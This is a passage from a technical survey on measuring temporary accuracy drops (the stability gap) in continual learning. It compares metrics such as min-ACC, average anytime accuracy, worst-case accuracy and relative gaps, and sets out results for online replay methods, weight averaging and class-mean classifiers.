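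They did redraw the images at every reading when they compared sample sizes. On Split-MiniImageNet, windowed forgetting over 100 readings was 64.2 points with all test images and 71.6 with 100 per task. The increase of 7.4 points is about half the 14-point bias calculated above, and it probably comes mostly from readings before the fall, some of which would have been too high. Accuracy at the bottom was close to zero, where sampling error is very small. Min-ACC hardly changed (0.5% and 0.3%) because it had almost no room to fall.

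De Lange and colleagues conclude that 1,000 images approximate the full test set well. The results on Split-MNIST support this, since min-ACC is 73.0% on 1,000 images and 72.3% on the full test set. Split-MiniImageNet cannot be used to test the claim because each of its tasks has only 500 test images.

If every reading uses the same subset of images, an unchanging model gets the same score all 200 times, so the minimum has no downward bias. That score can still be too high or too low because the subset is a sample. Subtracting one reading from another to measure a drop cancels this error as long as the model gets the same images right, but some noise returns as the model starts to make different mistakes.

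*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025) tests every 500 steps on a subset of 1,000 examples from each validation set, using the same random seed in every run. The shared subset makes training curves easy to compare, but averaging over runs cannot reduce the sampling error it introduces. Drawing a new subset for each run and keeping it throughout that run would let averaging reduce this error while keeping the points on each curve comparable. With 100 images and five runs, the error in the average would be about 2.2 points, instead of 5 with a shared subset.

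Small test sets are common when testing is frequent. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues (2023) tested after every batch on a held-out 5% of the data. For CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, that is about 125 images per task, so one image changes a task's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) recommends measuring what forgetting statistics would be without any forgetting, and notes that this takes only a few lines of code. For min-ACC, one could freeze the model at a task boundary, test it 200 times with the same sampling procedure and record the lowest accuracy. Only a drop below that level is evidence of a stability gap.

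### The cost of frequent testing

De Lange and colleagues express the extra cost of frequent testing, compared with one test per task, as

(iterations per task) / (evaluation interval).

For Split-MiniImageNet at an interval of 1, the ratio is 200. The number of old tasks to test also grows during the run. Testing 500 images for each of up to 20 tasks after each of the 4,000 iterations takes about 21 million predictions, while training processes about one million images, counting repeats. If training on an image takes three times as much computation as testing on one, testing takes about seven times as much computation as training overall.

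An interval of 10 would cut the 21 million predictions to 2.1 million, and a sample of 100 images per task would cut them to 4.2 million. On Split-MNIST, the longer interval raised min-ACC by 4.4 points. The smaller sample lowered it by 2.9 points, but that drop is within the variation between runs.

The same number of tests is better used if most of them come just after each task switch. Pusch and colleagues tested their reinforcement-learning agents every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps of each task and every 250 steps after that. On Split-MiniImageNet, testing at each of the first 50 iterations and every tenth one afterwards would need 65 readings per task instead of 200. Software can test much less often by default. The *evaluation* module of CapyMOA, a library for learning from data streams, makes one evaluation pass per task unless the user asks for more.

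The model cannot learn from images held out for testing, so De Lange and colleagues tried measuring accuracy on training images instead. On Split-MiniImageNet, min-ACC was 0.5% with either kind of image, but windowed forgetting over 100 readings was 79.9 points on training images and 64.6 on test images. The model fits its training images better, so its accuracy on them falls from a higher starting point. De Lange and colleagues consider training data a good way to monitor stability, but one that overestimates forgetting.

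The matching min-ACC values are weak evidence for this, because both are almost zero. Split-MNIST is a better test, and its values were also close (72.6% on training images and 73.0% on test images). In practice, a continual learner may have kept only the old images in its replay memory. It trains on these repeatedly, so measuring accuracy on them would probably overestimate its accuracy on old tasks.

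Testing can also run in parallel with training, with a second processor testing a saved copy of the model while the first continues to train. The evaluation interval is then the time one test takes, which grows with the number of tasks. If testing one task takes as long as five training iterations, testing 20 tasks takes as long as 100 iterations, and the last task of a Split-MiniImageNet run would get only two accuracy measurements. Drops in accuracy late in the run would be easier to miss, so the model could seem to become more stable. Saving copies at fixed iterations and testing them afterwards avoids this problem but requires more storage.

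### Runs of different length

A task's minimum accuracy can only stay the same or fall as a run continues. Suppose accuracy on task 1 has a low of 40% during task 2 and 30% during task 3. The minimum reported for task 1 is 40% if the run stops after task 2 but 30% if it continues through task 3, even though the model and training were identical through task 2. In a sequence of 20 tasks, the first task goes through 19 switches and the nineteenth goes through one, so min-ACC also averages over tasks with very different numbers of chances to collapse. More readings also increase the bias from noise. In the earlier example with 100 images, going from 200 to 2,000 readings lowers the expected minimum by another 3.5 points.

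Training for more iterations does not always lower the minimum accuracy, because other training settings usually change too. When Hess and colleagues trained replay on rotated digits, testing after every iteration, min-ACC was 86.8% with one pass over the data and 83.1% with several, even though the one-pass runs took about 6,000 iterations per task instead of 2,000. The one-pass runs also used much smaller batches and a learning rate ten times lower. The lower learning rate may well explain the higher minimum, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of run length.

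Using a fixed period after each task switch makes runs easier to compare. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) takes the lowest accuracy in the thousand batches after each switch and averages the drop over four switches. It measures accuracy every 50 batches, so each minimum comes from about 20 readings and could miss a very brief collapse.

### What to report with a minimum

Chan and colleagues ask researchers to state the window size, the evaluation frequency and the length of training, and to keep them constant within a comparison. To make a minimum reproducible, a continual-learning paper needs to state:

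- the evaluation interval in iterations, any changes to it during the run, and when the first reading after a switch takes place
- the number of test images per task, and whether the same images serve for every reading and every run
- the number of tasks, the iterations per task and the batch size
- the tasks and iterations that the minimum covers, and the order of averaging and minimising
- the number of runs and the variation between them
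- for windowed measures, the length of the window in iterations as well as readings

An interval given only in epochs, or full passes over a task's data, does not specify how many iterations separate the readings, because that depends on the size of the task. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* computes min-ACC from readings at the end of each epoch, with training batches of 128 images. An epoch is at least 78 iterations when CIFAR-100 is split into five tasks, but may be as few as 39 when it is split into ten. The min-ACC for either split is not comparable with a minimum over every iteration.

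Measures with the same name can also be calculated differently. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* tests after every iteration, but only on the first task. It calculates average minimum accuracy by taking the first task's lowest accuracy during each later task and averaging these values. In the earlier example, with lows of 40% and 30%, this gives 35%. The original min-ACC would use only the 30% for task 1 and average it with the minimum for task 2.

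Even with all these details, another run may not give exactly the same minimum. De Lange and colleagues published their code and settings, but they allowed small variations in the GPU computations to save time, and they warn that results may differ slightly. Publishing every accuracy measurement from every run would let others recalculate the minimum for a longer interval or a shorter sequence.

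## Nine online methods on Split-CIFAR-100 and their changing ranks

In online continual learning, new examples arrive only once, in small batches (often of ten), and the network may have to make a prediction at any moment. In their 2023 evaluation of online methods, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues say that a method needing long training before each prediction isn't an online method. Testing at the end of each task doesn't show whether a method can predict well at any moment, so many online studies average accuracy over the whole stream instead.

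### Average accuracy over the whole stream

Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, use average anytime accuracy (AAA), which they credit to a 2020 paper. If k tasks have started by iteration t, including the current one, and the stream lasts N iterations, then

- AA(t) = (1/k) · Σ A(i, t), summed over i = 1 to k
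- AAA = (1/N) · Σ AA(t), summed over t = 1 to N

In practice they tested after every tenth update and averaged those readings.

*Online Continual Learning on Class Incremental Blurry Task Configuration with Anytime Inference* (2021) plots accuracy against the number of examples seen and measures the area under the curve. If the accuracy readings are evenly spaced, this area divided by the stream's length is their mean, so the two measures are equivalent.

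AAA and area under the curve are both low for methods that work well only at certain moments. GDumb, which learns only from its stored examples, had the highest final accuracy (61.3%) of any continual method that Caccia and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 with their largest memory. They gave it an AAA of zero because it does all its training after the stream ends. The 2021 paper compares its own method, CLIB, with Rainbow Memory, which does most of its training at the end of each task. Rainbow Memory scored 61.5% when accuracy was averaged over task boundaries but 23.4% by area under the curve, while CLIB scored 73.6% and 70.4%.

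Brief drops in accuracy, even deep ones, hardly affect AAA. *Improving Online Continual Learning Performance and Stability with Temporal Ensembles* (2023) therefore recommends AAA as an indicator of performance over training, but not of worst-case performance.

AAA also falls at a task switch because the new task immediately enters the average with an accuracy near zero. When the second task starts, a network with 80% accuracy on the first drops to an average of about 40%, even if it has forgotten nothing. A method that learns new tasks slowly therefore loses AAA at every switch.

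Like average incremental accuracy, AAA gives early tasks far more weight than late ones, so failing to learn the last task would hardly lower it.

### The 2023 comparison

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues compared nine methods, all of which store old images. ER is plain replay, and ER + LwF adds distillation. MIR replays the stored images whose loss would rise most after an update on the new batch. ER-ACE trains the network to distinguish the class of each new image only from other classes in the same batch, which protects the old classes from the first large updates. DER++, which is unrelated to the DER that adds networks, also stores the network's earlier outputs and trains it to reproduce them. RAR alters stored images to make them harder to classify. SCR trains the network to give images of the same class similar features, then assigns each test image to the class with the nearest average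 features. The other two are A-GEM and GDumb.

They split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes, with a different class order for each of five seeds, and ran every method with a small ResNet-18 and a memory of 2,000 images. They trained on each batch of ten new images three times, each time with a fresh sample from memory. They tuned every method with 200 trials on the first four tasks. For reference, they trained ER on the same images in shuffled order.

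The results below are percentages. Final accuracy is measured on the test set. AAA and worst-case accuracy (WC-ACC) are measured after every batch on held-out training images. WC-ACC combines min-ACC with accuracy on the newest task.

| Method | Final accuracy | AAA | WC-ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER + LwF | 30.4 | 39.2 | 15.3 |
| ER-ACE | 29.9 | 38.5 | 14.9 |
| MIR | 29.4 | 33.1 | 11.6 |
| DER++ | 29.3 | 37.5 | 13.4 |
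| SCR | 28.3 | 42.1 | 20.3 |
| ER | 28.2 | 36.6 | 12.5 |
| RAR | 28.2 | 38.2 | 14.9 |
| GDumb | 18.5 | – | – |
| A-GEM | 3.1 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Shuffled reference | 35.3 | – | – |

MIR has the third-highest final accuracy but ranks second to last on both other measures. SCR ranks fifth on final accuracy and first on the other two.

SCR's lead in WC-ACC is better supported than MIR's lead in final accuracy. MIR leads by 1.1 points in final accuracy, only about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference, so the two methods may well be equally good at the end. SCR leads by 8.7 points in WC-ACC, about twelve times the standard error. The newest task can't account for all of that lead, because with 20 tasks it contributes at most 5 of the 100 possible points. Even if SCR had classified every image in the newest task correctly and MIR had classified none correctly, min-ACC would still be about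 16% for SCR and 12% for MIR.

Accuracy over time explains much of the difference in AAA. MIR's average accuracy started low and later caught up with ER-ACE's, while SCR's started high and the other methods gradually caught up. SCR was also more stable at task switches. When the fifth task began, ER's accuracy on the fourth task dropped sharply, but SCR's did not.

AAA and WC-ACC rank the eight methods that have both scores in the same order, except that ER-ACE and RAR tie on WC-ACC. Final accuracy ranks them differently. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues describe AAA and WC-ACC as moderately correlated and note that the formulas don't guarantee this correlation. A method with brief but deep drops in accuracy, for example, could have a high AAA and a low WC-ACC.

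### Why SCR's lead is hard to interpret

SCR's advantage disappears on Split-TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes in 20 tasks. The memory there held 4,000 images, and each new batch got nine training passes.

| Method | Final accuracy | AAA | WC-ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER-ACE | 23.6 | 35.0 | 16.8 |
| MIR | 21.3 | 31.0 | 15.2 |
| ER | 21.2 | 33.9 | 15.2 |
| SCR | 16.9 | 30.7 | 12.3 |

SCR now has the lowest score of these four on every measure, although its AAA is practically level with MIR's.

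The CIFAR-100 comparison was also uneven. The other replay methods drew ten stored images for each training pass, but SCR drew 118 because its loss function needs many images to compare, so each of its passes covered 128 images instead of 20. SCR also used stronger image augmentation. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues had planned to tune the size of the replay batch for every method, but a large batch always did best when they tuned on four tasks. With so few tasks, 2,000 stored images cover the old data well, and repeating them is close to the best strategy.

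They then gave ER the same replay batch as SCR, using a memory of 8,000 images.

| Method | Replay batch | Final accuracy | AAA | WC-ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 10 | 34.9 | 39.1 | 13.2 |
| ER | 118 | 43.0 | 52.7 | 30.7 |
| SCR | 118 | 43.5 | 50.2 | 32.6 |

The larger replay batch removed about 90% of SCR's lead in WC-ACC and put ER ahead on AAA. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that SCR's good results here probably come more from the batch size than from its loss function. That seems right for a memory of 8,000 images, but they did not repeat the test with 2,000, where the original reversal occurred. A large replay batch also does not guarantee success, since SCR used one on Split-TinyImageNet too. With only 500 stored images on CIFAR-100, SCR's WC-ACC was 8.5%, barely above ER's 7.7% and below ER-ACE's 11.5%.

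Ranks also reverse when all methods use the same replay batch size, which Caccia and colleagues fixed at ten images in their own experiments. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, MIR had higher final accuracy than iCaRL (20.6% against 17.3%) but lower AAA (23.6% against 26.3%). Like SCR, iCaRL classifies by the nearest class average. iCaRL also used about seven times as much computation as MIR, which confounds this comparison.

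*Layerwise Proximal Replay* (LPR) followed the 2023 protocol with ten seeds and a replay batch of ten. It reports 29.4% final accuracy, 35.9% AAA and 12.6% WC-ACC for ER, close to the original figures. Adding LPR, which limits how quickly the network's internal response to stored images changes, raised these to 33.3%, 42.5% and 19.3%. A method can therefore reach a WC-ACC near SCR's without a larger replay batch, although LPR regularly passes the whole memory through the network to calculate its limits.

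Another apparent reversal in the same paper involves a version of ER that averages the network's weights over training. It beat ER with LPR on final accuracy (37.3% against 33.3%) but had a much lower AAA (36.7%) and WC-ACC (12.3%), both almost identical to plain ER's. The tests during training may have used the weights before averaging, in which case the low scores would not describe the averaged model.

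### Cumulative forgetting

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues advise against using ordinary forgetting in class-incremental learning, whether online or not, because it includes the accuracy lost as the number of classes grows. Their cumulative forgetting measure excludes that loss. It uses b(k, t), the accuracy at time t on the images of tasks 1 to k when predictions are limited to those tasks' classes. The measure is the difference between the highest b(k, t) and the current one, averaged over the earlier stages k.

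Suppose a network scores 70% on the first five classes just after learning them. At the end of the sequence, it scores 30% on images from those classes when choosing among all hundred classes, but 75% when choosing among only the original five. Ordinary forgetting for this task is 40 points, even though the network has become five points more accurate at distinguishing the five classes from each other.

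The 2023 results follow this pattern. Ordinary forgetting was high and grew along the stream, while cumulative forgetting showed a small, fairly constant improvement for most methods. The printed formula for cumulative forgetting can never show an improvement, because its maximum includes the current reading. The plotted values must have come from a slightly different calculation.

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues attribute the improvement to underfitting. A network that sees each image once has not finished learning a task when the next one starts, and it keeps learning the earlier task through replay. MIR improved most because it started lowest, while SCR stayed about level. Cumulative forgetting therefore has the same weakness as backward transfer, since both favor methods that start poorly.

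Ordinary forgetting has some merit as a measure. All methods on a benchmark face the same growth in the number of classes, so part of the effect of that growth should cancel when they are compared. Users also need the model to choose among all hundred classes, so accuracy lost to confusion between tasks matters to them. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* is one paper that still uses ordinary forgetting.

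### Features that survive the drops

A low WC-ACC could mean that the network repeatedly destroys and rebuilds its internal features, or that the features survive but the final classification layer stops using them well. Linear probing helps distinguish these cases. At a task boundary, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues froze the feature extractor and trained a new linear classifier on all the training data seen so far. The new classifier's accuracy measures how much useful information the features contain.

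| Method | Final accuracy | Probed accuracy | WC-ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled reference | 35.3 | 45.8 | – |
| ER | 28.2 | 44.9 | 12.5 |
| MIR | 29.4 | 43.4 | 11.6 |
| ER-ACE | 29.9 | 42.4 | 14.9 |
| SCR | 28.3 | 37.0 | 20.3 |

ER's features were almost as good as those of the network trained on shuffled data. A new classifier raised accuracy by 10.5 points for the shuffled network and 16.7 for ER. About 6 of the 7.1 points between their final accuracies therefore came from the classifier, and about 1 from the features. On Split-TinyImageNet, ER's accuracy with a new classifier was slightly higher than the shuffled network's (35.6% against 34.3%).

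Of these four methods, the one with the highest WC-ACC has the worst features, while ER has the best features and a low WC-ACC. ER evidently built good features despite repeated drops in accuracy. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suggest that if stability and feature quality are not directly linked, enforcing stability during training may not be essential, and some method added on top could provide it.

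That argument holds for someone who only needs good features at the end, but not for anyone who needs predictions during a drop. The continual learner also cannot train the probe's classifier itself, because it no longer has the old data. The probing took place only at task boundaries, so the features may still have deteriorated during the drops and then recovered. The shuffled reference is also a modest standard, since it trained on a single pass through the data with the same limited computation as ER and classified only 35.3% of test images correctly.

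### AAA without the anytime readings

Some recent papers use the name AAA for a different quantity. Wu, Wang and Lin (2026), in *From Generic to Dedicated*, define it as

AAA = (1/T) · Σ (1/i) · Σ R(i, j), with the outer sum over i = 1 to T and the inner sum over j = 1 to i,

where T is the number of tasks and R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after the network has learned task i. Every reading comes from a task boundary, so this is average incremental accuracy under another name. *STAIL* (2026), on medical images, uses the same formula for its "average anytime AUC".

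The change matters most for the methods that AAA was meant to expose. Under this definition, GDumb could retrain from its memory at each task boundary and get full credit, and Rainbow Memory would score nearer to 61.5% than to 23.4%. The average no longer reflects slow learning within a task or drops after a switch. A paper's formula shows which version it uses, because the original includes an iteration or batch index and the boundary version has only task indices.

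Wu and colleagues propose SPIN, an optimizer that combines a fast-moving and a slow-moving copy of the weights. They tested it with eleven online methods on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Replacing plain gradient descent with SPIN raised the methods' mean final accuracy from 32.7% to 36.5% and their mean "AAA" from 41.9% to 46.9%. The gain in AAA shows that the networks were also more accurate at earlier task boundaries, but not whether the drops between boundaries became shallower. Measuring those drops would be a natural test for an optimizer designed for stability.

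Their tables add to the evidence on SCR because every method drew 64 stored images per update. With plain gradient descent, SCR finished at 29.8% and ER at 27.9%, and their boundary averages were 42.6% and 36.9%. So some of SCR's early advantage remained when the replay batches were equal, though it still used a different kind of classifier. The ranks also changed between measures. OnPro, a replay method from 2023, finished at 32.4%, ahead of SCR, but its boundary average was lower, at 38.1%.

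The label AUC is also ambiguous, and two papers use it for measures that don't involve accuracy over time. *STAIL* uses it for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows how well a classifier's scores separate positive from negative cases. *Class-Incremental Learning: A Survey* uses it for the area under a curve of accuracy against memory size, to compare methods that do best at different sizes.

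Other recent work keeps the original meaning. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Randomized Representations in Online Continual Graph Learning* (Donghi, Zambon and colleagues, 2025) averages performance readings taken after every small batch. *AIR* (2024) reports three figures: the mean of readings taken about every 1,000 new examples, the mean at the ends of its five training phases, and the final result. On CIFAR-100, the first mean uses about 50 readings, enough to reveal a method that is unusable between phase boundaries but too few to detect most brief drops.

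*Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) reports both area under the curve and final accuracy for a pretrained network on CIFAR-100. Some classes recur across tasks in its stream, which blurs the task boundaries. Replacing ten selectable prompts with a single one raised the area under the curve from 79.9% to 81.1% and final accuracy from 82.1% to 82.4%. The standard deviations over five seeds were about two points, so the result supports the paper's claim that prompt selection is unnecessary more strongly than it supports any ranking. *Online Versatile Incremental Learning* (2026) uses the same two measures, neither of which measures minimum accuracy.

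*Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* reports anytime accuracy, worst accuracy and online accuracy, which is the share of each incoming batch that the network classifies correctly before training on it. The paper's own system, which restricts the weights that replay may change, scored 97.7% on online accuracy, compared with 97.0% for DER++. DER++ scored 1.7 points higher on anytime accuracy and 6.5 points higher on worst accuracy, because unrestricted replay restores accuracy on old tasks faster. A third system, which restored accuracy on old tasks only during a separate offline phase, scored 87.6% on online accuracy.

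## Relative drops, averaged weights and the classification head

A worst-case accuracy of 12% can come from a model that is usually about 14% accurate, or from one that usually reaches 28% and sometimes loses more than half of that. Min-ACC and WC-ACC are absolute accuracies, so a method that becomes more accurate overall scores higher on both, even if its drops are just as deep. They also stop distinguishing between methods once accuracy on old tasks reaches zero, as it did for replay on Split-CIFAR10. Dividing a drop by the model's own accuracy makes it easier to compare methods with different overall accuracy, but any method that falls to zero has a relative drop of 100%, whatever its accuracy was before.

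### Drops as a share of accuracy

In *Improving Online Continual Learning Performance and Stability with Temporal Ensembles*, Soutif-Cormerais, Carta and van de Weijer define the relative accuracy gap as

RAG = (ACC − WC-ACC) / ACC.

Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues, in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, compare an old task's lowest accuracy during a new task with its accuracy just before. For old task i and new task k, their stability-gap score is

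SG(k, i) = [A(i, t_{k−1}) − min A(i, n)] / A(i, t_{k−1}),

where the minimum covers the readings taken during task k. Lower values of both measures are better. The invented runs below have two tasks each, and all figures are percentages.

| Learner | Old task before | Old task, lowest | Old task at end | New task at end | RAG | SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, recovers | 90 | 45 | 80 | 90 | 20.6 | 50 |
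| Accurate, never recovers | 90 | 45 | 45 | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| Inaccurate, recovers | 8 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 33.3 | 75 |

The inaccurate learner looks worse on both measures, even though it lost only 6 points and the accurate ones lost 45. Its score is also far noisier. With 1,000 test images, a single reading has a standard error of about 0.9 points at either 8% or 90% accuracy. That error is 11% of the lower starting accuracy and 1% of the higher one.

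RAG counts only accuracy that the model later regains, so the learner that never recovers gets a perfect score of zero. Plain fine-tuning, which permanently loses accuracy on old tasks, would score about the same. The stability-gap score counts the whole drop, whether or not the model recovers, and is always 100% when accuracy falls to zero. Neither measure is informative without the final accuracy.

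Harun and Kanan (2023), in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, use "stability gap" to mean yet another quantity. They divide accuracy on old data at each iteration by the final accuracy of a jointly trained model, average this ratio over training, and subtract the average from one. A model that stays at 72% throughout, with a joint reference of 90%, therefore has a gap of 20% although its accuracy never dropped. Harun and Kanan object that De Lange and colleagues' measures cannot be used to compare models because they express the largest drop relative to the same model's best performance. Windowed forgetting does this, but min-ACC is an absolute accuracy.

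Wu and colleagues report a fourth measure, relative forgetting, which divides the drop in a task's accuracy by its best accuracy but uses only accuracies measured at task boundaries. For the accurate learner that recovers, it would show an 11% loss on the old task but would not reflect the fall to 45%.

### Testing an average of past weights

Soutif-Cormerais, Carta and van de Weijer used RAG to study a change that leaves training untouched. Next to the network in training, they kept a second copy whose weights θ̄ are a moving average of the training weights θ:

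θ̄(t) = λ · θ̄(t−1) + (1 − λ) · θ(t), with λ = 0.99.

Training updated the original model, but the tests used a copy whose weights were an exponential moving average of the original's. Just after a collapse that lasts ten updates, the weights from those updates make up only 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of the average, so the copy can remain accurate while the original fails.

They applied this to five online replay methods, with six runs each. The percentages below are from before and after averaging, on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, with 2,000 stored images. Final accuracy was measured on the test set, and the other two measures were computed on held-out training images after every new batch.

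| Method | Final accuracy | WC-ACC | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 9.9 → 14.0 | 5.8 → 13.1 | 43.0 → 5.6 |
| MIR | 10.6 → 14.9 | 6.3 → 14.3 | 39.6 → 5.4 |
| ER-ACE | 16.5 → 19.0 | 10.3 → 15.3 | 38.7 → 20.9 |
| DER++ | 18.2 → 23.2 | 4.5 → 19.7 | 75.8 → 16.7 |
| RAR | 27.6 → 35.4 | 11.8 → 32.4 | 57.0 → 7.9 |

Before averaging, RAR had the highest WC-ACC but the second-largest relative gap (RAG), losing a larger share of its accuracy than ER did. Low accuracy can inflate the relative gap here too. ER's RAG was higher on CIFAR-100 (43.0%) than on CIFAR-10 (31.0%), even though its absolute gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, at about 4 points compared with about 12.

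Weight averaging reduced the relative gap for every method, so WC-ACC did not rise only because final accuracy was higher. This result also makes a testing artefact the more likely explanation for the low WC-ACC that *Layerwise Proximal Replay* reports for ER with averaged weights. The size of the reduction varied, however. On Split-MiniImageNet, averaging reduced ER's gap from 59.6% to 7.9%, but ER-ACE's only from 54.2% to 44.6%.

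Some of the improvement in final accuracy is unrelated to task switches. A reference network trained on shuffled CIFAR-100 data, with the same image transformations as RAR, also gained 4.9 points from weight averaging.

The averaged copy becomes accurate on a new task more slowly because it still contains much of the old weights. A larger λ protects against longer drops and raised the final accuracy on CIFAR-100, but it lowered accuracy during the earlier tasks. Choosing λ well requires knowing roughly how many updates each task will take, which is usually unknown in online learning.

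Averaging also works only if the weights between two good models are good. Pusch and colleagues tested this on agents trained with four reinforcement-learning algorithms by mixing the weights from the ends of successive tasks in varying proportions. For SAC and its discrete version, the mixtures performed about as well on the first task as the models they came from, even though performance had dropped sharply during training. For DQN and DDPG, the mixtures performed much worse. A moving average combines many models instead of two, but the result suggests that its success on images may not carry over to other domains.

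### Replacing the linear classifier with class means

An averaged copy contains weights from before the drop, so its accuracy is a poor measure of what the current network has retained. Łapacz and colleagues kept the current weights and changed only the last step of classification.

An image classifier usually ends in a linear head, a trained layer that computes a score for each class from the image's features. This head was compared with a class-mean classifier, which picks the class with the nearest average features, as in iCaRL and SCR. The class-mean classifier averages the features of stored images for old classes and of current training data for new ones. It recomputes these averages from the current features, so it adjusts when the features change.

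They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for 100 epochs per task, storing 2,000 images, and repeated each experiment three times. The table gives percentages measured after the last task.

| Benchmark | Classifier | SG | min-ACC | WC-ACC | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | Linear head | 54.0 | 11.9 | 23.1 | 25.5 |
| | Class means | 23.9 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 35.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Linear head | 63.0 | 7.6 | 13.9 | 21.0 |
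| | Class means | 25.4 | 24.0 | 27.3 | 31.1 |
| ImageNet-100, 5 tasks | Linear head | 61.6 | 15.9 | 29.6 | 40.5 |
| | Class means | 29.9 | 39.2 | 47.3 | 52.2 |
| ImageNet-100, 10 tasks | Linear head | 49.2 | 17.5 | 24.8 | 32.4 |
| | Class means | 20.0 | 37.3 | 42.0 | 45.0 |

Using class means instead of the linear head cut the stability-gap score by more than half on every benchmark and raised final accuracy by 10 to 13 points, but lowered accuracy on the newest task. For CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, the min-ACC and WC-ACC values imply that accuracy on the newest task was about 71% with the linear head and about 57% with class means. The linear head is strongly biased towards new classes, and much of the gain on old tasks comes from removing this bias.

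Łapacz and colleagues also computed the class means from all training data seen so far, to separate the effect of the features from the effect of having few stored images. This gave stability-gap scores of 13.9%, 22.8%, 28.8% and 12.1%, in the order of the table. They conclude that the linear head causes most of the gap, and treat the rest as an upper bound on the features' contribution.

Their measurements support that conclusion less strongly than the scores suggest, because the score includes permanent losses. On CIFAR-100 in five tasks, the linear head's min-ACC was 11.9%, and the other figures imply that old tasks finished at about 15% on average. Only about 3 points of the loss were temporary, so the improvement there comes mainly from less ordinary forgetting. On the other three splits, old tasks regained about 8 to 14 points. Testing once per epoch will also have missed the briefest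 collapses.

Slowing down the feature extractor helped about as much as changing the classifier. In tests with a pretrained network, the researchers trained the features at a tenth of the head's learning rate. On a dataset of aircraft types, the stability-gap score fell from 62.2% to 27.0% with slower features, to 23.0% with class means, and to 10.4% with both. On a dataset of bird species, it fell from 20.9% to 13.0% with slower features and to 14.7% with class means. The more likely cause is therefore a mismatch between the two parts of the network, which arises when the features change and the head's weights for old classes no longer fit them.

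A better-trained linear head can also close much of the difference. SS-IL, a replay method designed to correct the bias towards new classes, had a stability-gap score of 36.1% with its linear head on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Classifying with class means instead lowered the score to 21.1%, but final accuracy was almost the same (31.8% with the linear head and 31.1% with class means). Training a new head alone for a few epochs before training the whole network did not help.

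These results show that the current network can still separate many of the old classes when it seems to have forgotten them, so a large part of the drop does not come from destroyed features. This adds to the evidence from the linear probes in the online comparison, which tested the features only at task boundaries. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* also supports this, because changing only the output layer in its networks for colour photographs reduced the drops.

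But some of the accuracy loss remains even when the class means are computed from all the old data. This doesn't prove that the features were damaged either, because a different classifier might recover more of the lost accuracy. Anyone using the network with its ordinary linear head still gets wrong answers during the drop, whether the problem is in the features or the head.

### Serving a stable copy during training

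A temporary drop in accuracy may seem harmless if a saved or averaged copy of the model can answer requests while another copy trains. For example, a company that updates a model overnight can keep the old version in service, test the new one in the morning and switch only if it passes. Only accuracy at the switch would then matter, so the final average and the lowest final task accuracy would be enough.

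Even then, the drop could waste computation. Hess and colleagues suggest that avoiding it may take less computation than repeatedly relearning old tasks, and may lead to a better final model. Harun and Kanan have the same concern about large deployed models, which companies often retrain from scratch when their accuracy declines. They added new classes to a network pretrained on ImageNet, using a method that gives the new classes better starting weights, softens their training targets and limits how far the network can change. The method needed 16.7 times fewer updates than joint training, but this reduction reflects all three changes, and part of it may have little to do with the stability gap.

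The evidence that reducing the drops produces a better final model is weaker. The neuromodulation study reduced the drops without the improvement in final performance that Hess and colleagues had hoped for, and averaging weights at test time cannot reduce the amount of training.

A saved copy is much less useful to a system that must act while it learns, because the copy has not been trained on the new task. Suppose the accurate learner in the first table gets equal numbers of requests about old and new classes. A copy saved before the switch answers 90% of the old-class requests correctly and none of the new ones, or 45% overall. At its lowest point, the learner answers 45% of the old-class requests correctly, so it does better than the copy overall only if it already answers more than 45% of the new ones correctly. By the end of the task, it answers 85% of all requests correctly. Until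 it recovers, though, it loses up to half of its earlier accuracy on old classes, which could be unacceptable if mistakes on those classes are dangerous.

Soutif-Cormerais, Carta and van de Weijer give financial forecasting and online monitoring as examples of systems that have to predict during training. Their data streams may have no marked task boundaries, so nobody knows when to save a copy or when to switch back. An averaged copy avoids this problem by updating continuously, but it learns new tasks later. An agent that learns from its own actions has another problem if an old copy acts for it, because it then collects experience of the old behaviour instead of the new.

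An evaluation should measure min-ACC on the copy of the network that answers requests. The averaged weights can have a high min-ACC even when the training network has a low one, so one score can't substitute for the other.

### Measures that still vary at zero accuracy

Accuracy measures only whether the network's top answer is right. Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *The Gentle Collapse*, propose six measures that use the probabilities the network assigns to all classes (its softmax output). They give the example of two networks that both misclassify an image of class 0. One assigns the four classes probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01, and the other 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. Both have an accuracy of zero, but the first is nearly right because it gives class 0 a probability only 0.01 below that of its top answer.

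Let p be the probability of the true class, p_max the highest probability, r the true class's rank and C the number of classes. Each measure is an average over test images, and higher is better.

| Measure | Formula for one image | Nearly right | Far off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion margin | 1 + p − p_max | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| True-label rank | 1 − (r − 1)/(C − 1) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Log rank | 1 − ln r / ln C | 0.50 | 0 |
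| Reciprocal rank | (C − r) / [(C − 1) · r] | 0.33 | 0 |
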